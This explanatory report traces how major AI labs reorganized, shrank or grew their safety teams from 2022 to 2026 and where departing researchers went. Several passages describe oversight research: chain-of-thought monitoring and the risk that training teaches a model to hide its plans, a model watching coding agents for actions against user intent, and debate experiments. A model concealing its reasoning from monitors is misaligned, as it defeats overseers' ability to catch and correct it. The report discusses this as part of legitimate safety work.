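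The assessments continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company determined on August 7 that its Astra models might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some of the testing behind that decision probably began before the end of July, so the decision is better evidence that the process survived the change than that it will work as well in future.

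According to the same statement's estimate, monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the model activity it covers. The 2023 promise to Superalignment was also 20%, but it was for research on how to control models that didn't exist yet, while monitoring checks models that OpenAI is already training and using.

### Departures and Robinson's resignation

Other senior people left OpenAI's safety groups that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, as well as Heidecke and Achiam, and cites a Wired report that the alignment teams were in the middle of a "messy reorganization". Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in July without a public announcement, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*. One of Axios's sources saw the wider executive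 departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, but those departures included commercial executives, so the comment is weak evidence about any one safety leader.

David Robinson quit OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, he argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted standards closer to those of a nuclear plant.

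Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). In an NPR interview with Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he repeated that the culture was "broken". OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

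Chen and Robinson both described a company that was releasing models quickly. Chen concluded that safety staff should work more closely with researchers, while Robinson concluded that the company needed to take more care even if that slowed it down. If Robinson is right, neither changing who safety staff report to nor restoring the old teams would solve the problem.

Robinson resigned after reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The resignation and the dismissals have no known connection. Dismissals over an alleged leak differ from a reorganization, but both leave fewer experienced people to do the work.

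### Google: growth inside the merged lab

At Google, the main team working on the safety of future AI systems grew after Brain and DeepMind merged. DeepMind had long employed researchers to study how people could keep control of AGI, and Shane Legg, one of its founders, supported their work. Brain's researchers had also worked on safety, but in smaller groups. In February 2024, Google DeepMind created an AI Safety and Alignment organization under Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley. It brought DeepMind's AGI safety researchers together with people working on the safety of current Gemini models.

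The AGI safety team's leaders wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year, which comes to about 90% in total. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team during the same period, but the AGI safety team's growth shows that competition after ChatGPT did not force every large lab to break up its long-term safety team.

In 2024, Google divided its responsible AI staff between its trust and safety department and Google DeepMind. These teams dealt mostly with harms from existing systems, such as unfair treatment of particular groups. In January, Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, about 30 people who reviewed new products against the company's AI principles, and moved most of them to trust and safety. In April, Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind and sent other responsibility teams to trust and safety, where he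 said Google was investing more in testing.

Google gave no headcount for the Responsible AI teams before or after they moved from Manyika's division to Hassabis's. Pichai's memo shows that he wanted more testing, but not whether these teams gained people or could still choose their own research.

Dragan was still leading AI Safety and Alignment in 2025. The August 2026 overhaul gave Koray Kavukcuoglu the final say over Google DeepMind, presumably including its safety staff. SiliconANGLE's coverage of the lab's top jobs doesn't mention a new head of safety. It reports that Hassabis will work with Pichai on strategic and global issues relating to AI, which could include safety policy, but that isn't the same as managing safety researchers. The overhaul changed who runs the lab, but it's unclear whether it changed anything within the safety teams. The lab's previous head also had to release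 Gemini on time, so the conflict of interest between meeting that schedule and overseeing safety isn't new.

### Meta and Microsoft: closer to the products

Meta broke up two such groups before it reorganized FAIR. In 2022 it closed its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen people who looked for possible harms from new products. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, which had worked since 2019 on problems such as biased training data. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, and others to AI infrastructure.

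Meta said that moving the team's members into a product group would bring them closer to the development of its main products, and that they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The team had already lost people in layoffs earlier in 2023, and it reportedly had little independence and had to negotiate at length with other departments before it could act. The move might have given its members more influence over each release, but they no longer had a leader whose main job was responsible AI.

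In June 2026, Meta recruited safety specialists from the startup Virtue AI, though Dawn Song's job may have been broader than safety. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reports that Song was interested in agents that are "economically valuable". When Meta parted ways with the people from Virtue AI in October, it said its safety research would continue, but it isn't clear who took over their task.

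Microsoft's ethics and society team, which helped designers and engineers apply the company's responsible AI principles to products, had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft reduced it to about seven in October 2022, mostly by moving people to other teams, and laid off the rest in March 2023, as it was adding OpenAI's models to its products.

In a recorded meeting after the team's first reduction, John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the team that senior executives were pressing him hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, but he refused and said that more of the work would be done inside the product teams. Some remaining employees found it hard to do their assigned work with so few people.

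Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said in May 2023 that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full-time. That was far more people than it had laid off in this field. But the ethics and society team had specialized in helping designers work out what the rules meant for a particular product. Product teams may have taken over some of that work, but the company-wide figure doesn't show how much.

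### Which work stopped?

| Team | When | Known size | What happened to the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | About 7, down from 30 | Team closed; some work probably stopped |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Unknown | Team closed; work reassigned |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety | 2023 to August 2024 | Up about 90% | Team enlarged inside the merged lab |
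| Google, Responsible AI | April 2024 | Unknown | Moved into the merged lab; change in size unknown |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | Unknown | Team closed; research reassigned, but the four-year program ended |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Unknown | Team closed; economics reassigned, the rest unclear |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | 7 | Team closed; staff reassigned |
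| OpenAI, Safety Systems | July 2026 | Unknown | Moved under a research leader; change in size unknown |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026 | Unknown | Closure disputed; work reassigned by subject |
| Meta, staff from Virtue AI | June to October 2026 | Unknown | Hired, then let go; fate of the work unclear |

No company in the table clearly stopped all of a team's work, partly because safety tasks are broad. If one person at Meta still checks training data for bias, the company can truthfully say that the work continues, even if ten people used to do it. A single label can mislead in the case of Superalignment, because OpenAI continued alignment research after May 2024 but gave up the separate team, its leaders and the four-year plan that went with the promise of compute.

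Google, Meta and Microsoft all argued that safety staff should be closer to the people who build models or products, and OpenAI said something similar about Superalignment and Safety Systems. That reasoning applies better to red-teaming than to Superalignment, which studied systems that nobody had built. It hardly applies to AGI Readiness, because judging whether a company is ready for AGI requires some distance from the people trying to build it.

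## Whether safety research gained or lost inside the model programs

Pichai and Mark Chen argued that safety staff would do more good near the people who build models. After leaving OpenAI, Jan Leike complained that his safety team had struggled to get compute, and Miles Brundage left partly to publish more freely. These claims mostly concern different kinds of work, so a company's safety research can gain staff and influence overall while one part of it shrinks.

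### What embedded staff can do

Embedded staff can study a model before outsiders can. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI said that many of its own teams were using the model before outside testers finished their safety tests. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, argues that this period of internal use matters because it is usually the first time a very capable model works on long tasks in contact with the outside world. If the model misbehaves then, probably only the company's own staff could notice.

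Safety researchers inside a model program can also change how the company trains a model. Many current models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to hide its plans instead of dropping them. OpenAI, which had publicly warned other companies about this, disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models in this way, to a limited extent. Its researchers corrected the rewards and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Finding and fixing the mistake required detailed access to the training process.

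Some results go straight into use. OpenAI has one of its most capable models read everything its employees' coding agents do, including their reasoning and their use of other software. The model alerts staff to actions that may go against a user's intentions or the company's security rules. This monitoring requires access to the agents' full chains of thought and a model strong enough to understand them.

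All this work requires access to the models, but safety researchers don't necessarily need to share a boss with the model builders. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own leaders and could still study the inside of GPT-4. In June 2024, a month after the team closed, OpenAI published a method that had found 16 million patterns in GPT-4's internal activity, some of which matched ideas people recognize. Sutskever and Leike were among the authors. Embedding safety researchers in the model programs makes model builders more likely to act on their findings, an advantage Meta's old Responsible AI team reportedly lacked.

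### What separate teams protect

A safety researcher sometimes has to tell a company that its new model isn't ready. Strauss and colleagues argue that the people best placed to monitor AI products have financial and reputational reasons to play down problems. They were writing about whole companies, but the same pressure exists inside a company, because an embedded researcher may report to someone whose job depends on releasing the model. A separate team avoids that conflict but still depends on the company's revenue, which is one reason Strauss and colleagues would rather give outside researchers access to data about how people use the products.

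Giving safety teams separate managers would not ensure that anyone acts on their warnings. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticized OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without top executives' agreement.

The argument about time has better historical support. Fortune pointed out in 2024 that researchers worried about future AGI had produced some of the most effective ways to control existing language models, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was closer to what they wanted. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices. Five years later, the method helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. Neither lab had a chatbot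 in 2017, so a manager who funded safety work only for the next product would have had little reason to pay for this research.

That history also partly supports embedding. The method became important only once researchers applied it to their company's main language models, which took a lot of engineering and many more human judgments. Separate teams may be better at starting such work and embedded staff at finishing it. If so, a company with only embedded staff will run short of new methods several years later.

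### Counts of safety papers

The Future of Life Institute publishes a count of each company's research on extreme risks. The count includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), supervision of very capable systems, and tests for dangerous abilities, but not papers on ordinary factual errors or the reports that accompany new models.

| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
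| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| January to May 2026 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

Google DeepMind's paper count fell from 13 to 11 in 2024, although its AGI safety team was growing quickly. The new staff may have been working on Gemini instead of writing papers, or stricter publication review may have held papers back. The count recovered in 2026, with seven papers in five months, a pace of about 17 a year. OpenAI's count peaked in 2024, the year it closed its Superalignment team, but some of those papers came from work the team had already done.

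With numbers this small, two or three papers can change the trend. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, compiled the list up to July 2025. The institute has extended it since, so some changes may come from different judgments about what to include. The list is made up mostly of papers, so it could also miss some of the work on the blog OpenAI started in December 2025 for unfinished alignment research.

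*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates the share of each lab's published work that concerns safety, using a Google model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. Anthropic's number of safety papers nearly doubled in 2025, so its share probably fell because it was publishing even more about other subjects. The comparison between companies is weak, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to feature in a blog while Google DeepMind's index lists papers of all kinds. The author also knows safety researchers at Google DeepMind who seem to find it harder to get resources or permission to publish, but this is secondhand.

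### Work before and after release

To study what safety papers cover, Strauss and colleagues used an OpenAI model to help identify research on safety or reliability. They found 1,178 such papers in their set of 9,439, which runs to March 2025. With credit for each paper divided among its authors, this research made up 16% of the five companies' papers and 12% of the six universities'.

The companies focused increasingly on work done before a model's release, mainly alignment and testing, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Only 4% of their generative AI papers covered subjects that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and models' factual errors. The universities' share was slightly higher, at 6%. When credit for joint papers was divided, the companies had only six papers on behavioral risks such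 as flattery and persuasion.

This counts against the claim that embedded staff keep safety research close to the product. They may study how people use it, but few of their results became public in that period. Companies may do much of this work privately, because they hold the usage records and a published study of harm to users could help someone sue them. OpenAI has become a little more open since the sample period ended, and its alignment blog now includes research on finding unknown kinds of misbehavior in real-world use.

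The 4% figure comes from a keyword search of titles and abstracts, so it misses papers that used other words. The sample also lacks a complete record of one of OpenAI's most cited papers, on training models to follow instructions. Sorting papers by stage was difficult too. In a rough check, two AI models classified 15 to 35% of testing papers as dealing substantively with problems after release, but both left many papers unclassified.

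The bigger limitation for judging the effect of consolidation is that the "before release" category includes both tests of next month's model and studies of how to supervise superhuman AI. The results suggest that companies neglected harms in current use, but they can't show whether near-term testing replaced long-horizon research.

An earlier review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, covered 80 safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024. It found none specifically about making interactions between several AI systems safe, either at the two companies that reorganized or at Anthropic, which had no older research lab to merge.

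### Safety staff and compute

Roughly 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, worked full-time on safety, according to figures from Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) cited in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves around 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

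Olson called this a rough estimate, and Mentat objects that it has no clear definition of safety work. The estimate also measures safety staff as a share of all employees, including salespeople. Epoch AI found that within a year sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 100 of them in safety, and 1,000 other employees. If it hires 2,000 salespeople, its safety share falls from 5% to 2.5%, but safety researchers are still 10% of its research staff.

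The companies could replace these estimates with real figures. The Future of Life Institute has asked them to state how many technical staff work mainly on safety and to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research.

| Survey | Gave a number | Gave no number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | xAI: 4 | OpenAI, Zhipu |
| December 2025 | Z.ai: 20 to 30 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
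| July 2026 | Z.ai: more than 10 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta |

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), xAI said that three of its four safety staff combined long-term research with improvements to its models. Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai, considered its number of safety staff confidential. It gave a figure for three teams in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and a lower figure for only one team in 2026, so the drop doesn't mean that it cut staff. OpenAI's 2026 answer named Johannes Heidecke as a leader of its safety teams, but the company announced his departure the same month.

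Companies disclose even less about compute. OpenAI's 2023 promise to Superalignment is still the best-known commitment. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and running models, but safety is not a separate category.

More is known about how much companies give to outside researchers. The Future of Life Institute lists a $7.5 million commitment from OpenAI to an international fund for alignment research, and a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. OpenAI's commitment is less than 0.02% of the roughly $50 billion it plans to spend on compute in 2026. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has promised at least $1 billion within a year, but that covers health and other causes as well as protecting society from AI risks.

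### Grades from outside reviewers

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, including "existential safety", which deals with plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Overall scores run from 0 to 4.3. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gives the earlier grades.

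| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, December 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | D | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | D | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | F | F |

Apart from Meta's, these changes are too small to mean much. The institute also added two indicators on safety incidents and military use between the editions. Technical safety research is only one of the 37 indicators, and companies get credit for things like answering the institute's survey. The index is therefore better evidence about policies and openness than about what researchers are working on.

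The timing of the indexes is also wrong for judging most reorganizations. The first came out in December 2024, after Google had merged its labs and OpenAI had closed Superalignment. The latest ends before the changes at OpenAI in July 2026 and at Google in August.

The index is more useful as a record of what happened to safety promises. In the first version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it would put development or release "on hold" if its safeguards fell behind a model's abilities. In the second version it said only that it might do so, and in the third it dropped the commitment. Meta replaced a rule to stop development at its highest risk level with one that allows development to continue with safeguards. Anthropic also gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, and whether it pauses now depends partly on what competitors do. Since companies with very different structures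 all weakened their promises, competition explains the change better than consolidation does.

### Interpretability and oversight after the reorganizations

Google DeepMind continued long-term safety research for at least two years after the merger. In July 2024 its researchers tested debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two copies of a strong model argued for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker model, standing in for a human judge, chose between them. Debate helped the judge most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. On other questions it had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone. The research was at an early stage, and no Gemini release depended on it. In April 2025 the lab published a long plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, including harm from systems that pursue goals their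 developers didn't intend.

Its interpretability research changed more. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks, explaining step by step how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. In December 2025 it announced a change to what it called "pragmatic" interpretability, according to the Future of Life Institute. The team now relies more on proxy tasks, measurable tests that stand in for a larger goal. For example, researchers can train a model to keep a secret and then check whether their method reveals it.

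The team said it made the change because partial understanding had already proved useful and more capable models had made better experiments possible. Its stated priority was still to make sure that AGI goes well. The change could also be read as a long-term project giving way to faster results. The merger is unlikely to have been the main cause, since it happened more than two and a half years earlier, although working in a lab with frequent releases may have made quick feedback more attractive. Interpretability researchers also faced short deadlines at Anthropic, which had no such merger, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had set a goal of being able to detect most problems in models by 2027.

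At OpenAI, part of the Superalignment team's agenda continued after the team ended. OpenAI listed "Automating Alignment", which had been the team's main plan, among its safety projects in both December 2025 and July 2026. Both lists also included interpretability. They show that someone still worked on these subjects, but not how many people did.

### Did near-term testing displace long-horizon work?

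A safety team can grow while its long-term research shrinks. Suppose a team of 30 has 20 people working on long-term problems and 10 testing current models. If the team grows by 90%, to 57, and 40 people now test models, only 17 work on long-term problems. Google DeepMind has published its AGI safety team's growth rate but not how many people do each kind of work, so we can't rule out a similar decline there. The debate research and the April 2025 plan make a large decline before mid-2025 unlikely.

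The case that model programs displaced safety research is stronger at OpenAI. The company closed its Superalignment team and has not since announced a comparable long-term commitment of compute, while its safety leaders have had to keep up with much faster releases.

Meta had less safety research to displace. After it formed Meta Superintelligence Labs, reviewers noted that it was testing its models more, both internally and with outsiders. The institute's list includes only four Meta papers on extreme risks from January 2025 to May 2026. Embedding safety staff may well have helped with testing, but there is little sign so far of a long-term safety research program alongside it.

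Faster AI progress makes this harder to judge, because long-term research can become near-term without changing subject. In 2023, supervising AI that does research better than people was a problem for the future. Under its current policy, Anthropic expects AI systems to do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments. Researchers who move from theorizing about such supervision to testing it on current models may be doing the same job at a later stage. It would be more worrying if nobody took their place on problems still several years away.

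To settle the question, a company would need to publish how many people and how much compute it has assigned, in each year since 2022, to safety problems that no planned release depends on. That would show whether long-horizon work has shrunk. It would also help to publish how often safety researchers were refused compute, and how many of their findings delayed a release or changed a model's training, to show whether embedded staff have gained influence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta presumably have most of this information already, since they have to assign people and processors to projects.

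## Where departing researchers took their work

When a company drops a line of research, the people who worked on it may continue it elsewhere. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's main safety researchers, left in May 2024, complaining that his team had struggled to get compute. He joined Anthropic the same month to work on much the same problems, including how weak supervisors can train stronger models.

Some projects are harder to move. Departing researchers keep their knowledge and reputation but must leave behind the company's code, private data and unreleased models. To continue the work, they need money, compute, colleagues and data from elsewhere, and a shortage of any one of these can end it.

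### A protein team that started again

In 2022, a team at Meta's FAIR lab used a language model trained on protein sequences to predict the structures of more than 600 million proteins, mostly from microbes. Meta laid the team off in 2023, before it brought FAIR together with a product group. The team's leader, Alexander Rives, then founded EvolutionaryScale with several colleagues, and the company raised $142 million.

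In June 2024, EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by researchers from a protein team that Meta had cut, released ESM3, a model that can design new proteins. One of its designs glows green and shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. The team could restart its work more easily because it had published its earlier methods and could train on public databases. In November 2025 the company became part of Biohub, a nonprofit funded by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan.

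### AMI Labs

LeCun's case is less clear-cut, because Meta was still supporting some work on world models when he left at the end of 2025. His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion to continue that work, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Michael Rabbat, who had worked on the V-JEPA video models at FAIR, also joined, so the company started with some of that expertise.

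This kind of research can start cheaply. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, the main I-JEPA training run would cost less than $2,400. A run using as many processor-hours as the largest of the first Llama models would cost about $2 million. AMI can afford many experiments of that size, though salaries and recordings of robots will take up much of its money.

The early results are mixed. Tech Times reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May 2026 included a proof in favor of JEPA's training target but showed that current models are still brittle. Other scientists may not see much of what comes next. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, names AMI as an example of secrecy among world model companies. FAIR was much more open, so the field could learn less even if AMI does exactly the research LeCun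 would have done at Meta.

### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, two of Gemini's technical leaders, started a company called Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. Dean wrote in *Jeff Dean on launching Discovery Loop* that the four had worked together for 14 to 30 years. The company is building AI that proposes an experiment, runs it, learns from the result and tries again, with thousands of experiments running in parallel. It will automate machine-learning research first and turn to problems in the physical world later, according to *Discovery Loop*, a page by Radical Ventures, one of the company's main investors.

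By December, the company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 staff, as Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round*. They built their own system for storing files, tracking code changes and scheduling experiments, and have since run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops. Dean says they are at least ten times as productive per person "as what we have seen elsewhere", but doesn't say how they measured this. The number of loops is also weak evidence of quality, since one loop might discover a better training method and another might save a second of processor time. The company is showing early results to a few other firms, but *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) describes its commercial plans as undefined.

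Google has kept ties to this research, so it should not be counted as dropped. Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop's seed round, and 钛媒体's *谷歌AI大地震* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article, reports that Google is providing compute for the first year and will continue to collaborate on research into machine-learning systems. Sergey Brin was also pushing Google DeepMind towards AI that improves itself, which is close to what Discovery Loop wants to build. Le told Wired that Discovery Loop might find a different transformer architecture. If it does, Google may benefit from an idea that its own Gemini team had little reason to look for.

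Most of the people on the independent projects that Dean and Vinyals had protected at Google did not become founders. Discovery Loop could not have employed them all, even if it had filled all 43 of its jobs from those projects.

### Who continued, who joined a rival and who disappeared from view

Other well-known researchers have raised large sums for work that may take years. David Silver, who led work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human text. Sutskever's SSI has raised about $3 billion and has no product. Liam Fedus, formerly of OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, formerly of Google DeepMind, started Periodic Labs, which uses AI and automated laboratories to look for new materials.

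| Group | Researchers | Left | Destination | Relation to their earlier work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory work outside | FAIR protein team | Meta, 2023 | EvolutionaryScale ($142 million) | Continued work that Meta had dropped |
| Exploratory work outside | Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | SSI (about $3 billion) | Mostly secret |
| Exploratory work outside | Liam Fedus, Ekin Dogus Cubuk | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Periodic Labs ($300 million) | Close to Cubuk's research, new for Fedus |
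| Exploratory work outside | Yann LeCun | Meta, end of 2025 | AMI Labs ($1.03 billion) | Continued work that was a low priority at Meta |
| Exploratory work outside | David Silver | Google DeepMind, around the start of 2026 | Ineffable Intelligence (about $1.1 billion) | Same method, broader goal |
| Exploratory work outside | Jeff Dean and three colleagues | Google, August 2026 | Discovery Loop ($1.2 billion) | New project with a goal Google shares |
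| Another flagship program | Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic | Continued the same safety research |
| Another flagship program | Joelle Pineau | Meta, 2025 | Cohere | From running FAIR to a company that sells language models |
| Another flagship program | John Jumper | Google, June 2026 | Anthropic | Unclear |
| Unknown | Andrew Tulloch | Meta, September 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |

A researcher's new employer is a poor guide to what they work on. Jumper had already moved from proteins to coding while at Google, so Anthropic might have hired him for either. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google for OpenAI in the same month. He had been one of Gemini's leaders, so his move shifted talent between two flagship programs and took nothing away from exploratory research.

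Tulloch belongs under "unknown" because Albergotti found it unclear why he left and whether he would continue his AI research. He had come to Meta from another startup, Thinking Machines.

### How far a billion dollars goes

Discovery Loop's billion-dollar seed round is large for a new company but small compared with the budgets these researchers left behind. 钛媒体 puts Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 at $195 billion to $205 billion, a rate that would match the seed round in about two days.

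That comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of Alphabet's equipment serves customers. OpenAI's research compute is a better comparison. If Discovery Loop spent everything it raised on compute over three years, it would spend $400 million a year, or 8% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. That is more than $9 million a year for each of Discovery Loop's 43 people. OpenAI spent that much per person in 2024 only if fewer than about 540 people shared its research compute. So Dean's statement that Discovery Loop runs experiments on a scale "on par with much larger organizations" is believable, at least for now.

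A startup can do the cheap, early part of exploratory research about as well as a large lab, and perhaps better, because its researchers don't lose processors to the next release. But to show that an idea works in a flagship-sized model, it will probably have to raise far more money or persuade a large company to run the test. A trial that took 1% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 would cost $500 million, and two such trials would use up all of Discovery Loop's money.

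Investors also have deadlines. LeCun, Dean and Silver could raise a billion dollars on their reputations before they had a product, but they will have to raise more money. If the results are late, their investors may press them for a product to sell, as many of these researchers' old employers did.

### Moves in the opposite direction

Some researchers have instead moved from smaller organizations to large companies. In 2026 Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014. Farhadi had been Ai2's chief executive, and Hajishirzi had led its open language model, OLMo, and a $152 million project with Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation. The Decoder reports that all three joined Mustafa Suleyman's superintelligence team at Microsoft AI while keeping their university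 posts. Microsoft AI also took in AI Frontiers that year.

Ai2's agenda had narrowed too. Its main funder is now a $3.1 billion foundation that prefers applied AI to expensive research on frontier models and is replacing annual funding with a system that requires Ai2 to submit proposals. So the researchers had a reason to leave that was unrelated to any company's reorganization. Their move also complicates Langford's description of Microsoft AI as a place that doesn't want research. Microsoft AI may want people who can build strong language models and be less interested in people who want to redesign them.

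How much the field loses depends on what happens to OLMo, Ai2's language model. Ai2 publishes the model's training data and code as well as the model itself, which lets university researchers study how a language model learns. That work could suffer if it is less useful to Microsoft than it was to Ai2, even if nobody at Microsoft is hostile to open research.

### What the famous cases leave out

Almost everyone in the table is there because a journalist or an investor wrote about them. Goldman counted at least eight top researchers who left FAIR in the year to April 2025. If ordinary turnover is about 10% a year, which is a guess, roughly 100 of the lab's 1,000 or so employees left in that time, and the public heard about fewer than one in ten of them.

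Researchers missing from a list of well-funded startups were probably less able than the famous ones to continue exploratory work. LeCun can raise a billion dollars for an idea that might take a decade, but a researcher three years out of a doctorate, with one good paper on an unfashionable method, usually can't and is more likely to take a job on someone else's language model. Such a list therefore overstates how much exploratory research survives. It also leaves out people who stayed and quietly changed subject.

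A fairer method is to trace everyone on a complete list, as the Financial Times did with the AlphaFold paper's authors. About three in four of the full-time staff among them were still at the company, a much higher share than the headlines about Jumper alone would have suggested. 钛媒体 reports more broadly that 10.8 people moved from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way, but it cites no source. Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show how many people moved or whether any of them had been doing exploratory work.

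### Why they left

Dean left on the day Google announced the overhaul of Google DeepMind. The founders had shown investors their slides a few weeks earlier, so they were already planning to go. The overhaul can't have surprised them into leaving, and their departure may have been one reason for it. 钛媒体 attributes the departure to a clash between research that could take ten years or more and a company that has to deliver every quarter. SiliconANGLE relays Pichai's account that Dean simply wanted to try something new.

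Money is an alternative explanation, since Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing in the summer of 2026 and people who joined in June could hope for valuable shares. But money often fails to keep people. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought Shazeer back, and he left again within two years.

Jacob Coxon worked on training more capable models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep), according to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026). Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company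 to spend too little on safety. Anthropic never had an older research lab to merge, so consolidation is a poor explanation for either resignation.

New York Magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who gave varied reasons for leaving. According to 虎嗅's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and others thought they could study job losses and social change better from outside. Miles Brundage made a similar choice after OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team. He founded AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies and had raised about $7.5 million when it launched, less than 1% of what AMI raised.

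A few departures from safety teams were dismissals, not protests. In 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source of a leak to the news site The Information and say they followed the working norms of the time.

Of the well-known departures, LeCun's is the one to which reorganization most plausibly contributed, but his older disagreement over language models probably mattered more.

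### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, asked safety-minded staff to quit the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he accepted that there are real reasons to stay, mainly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work at the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

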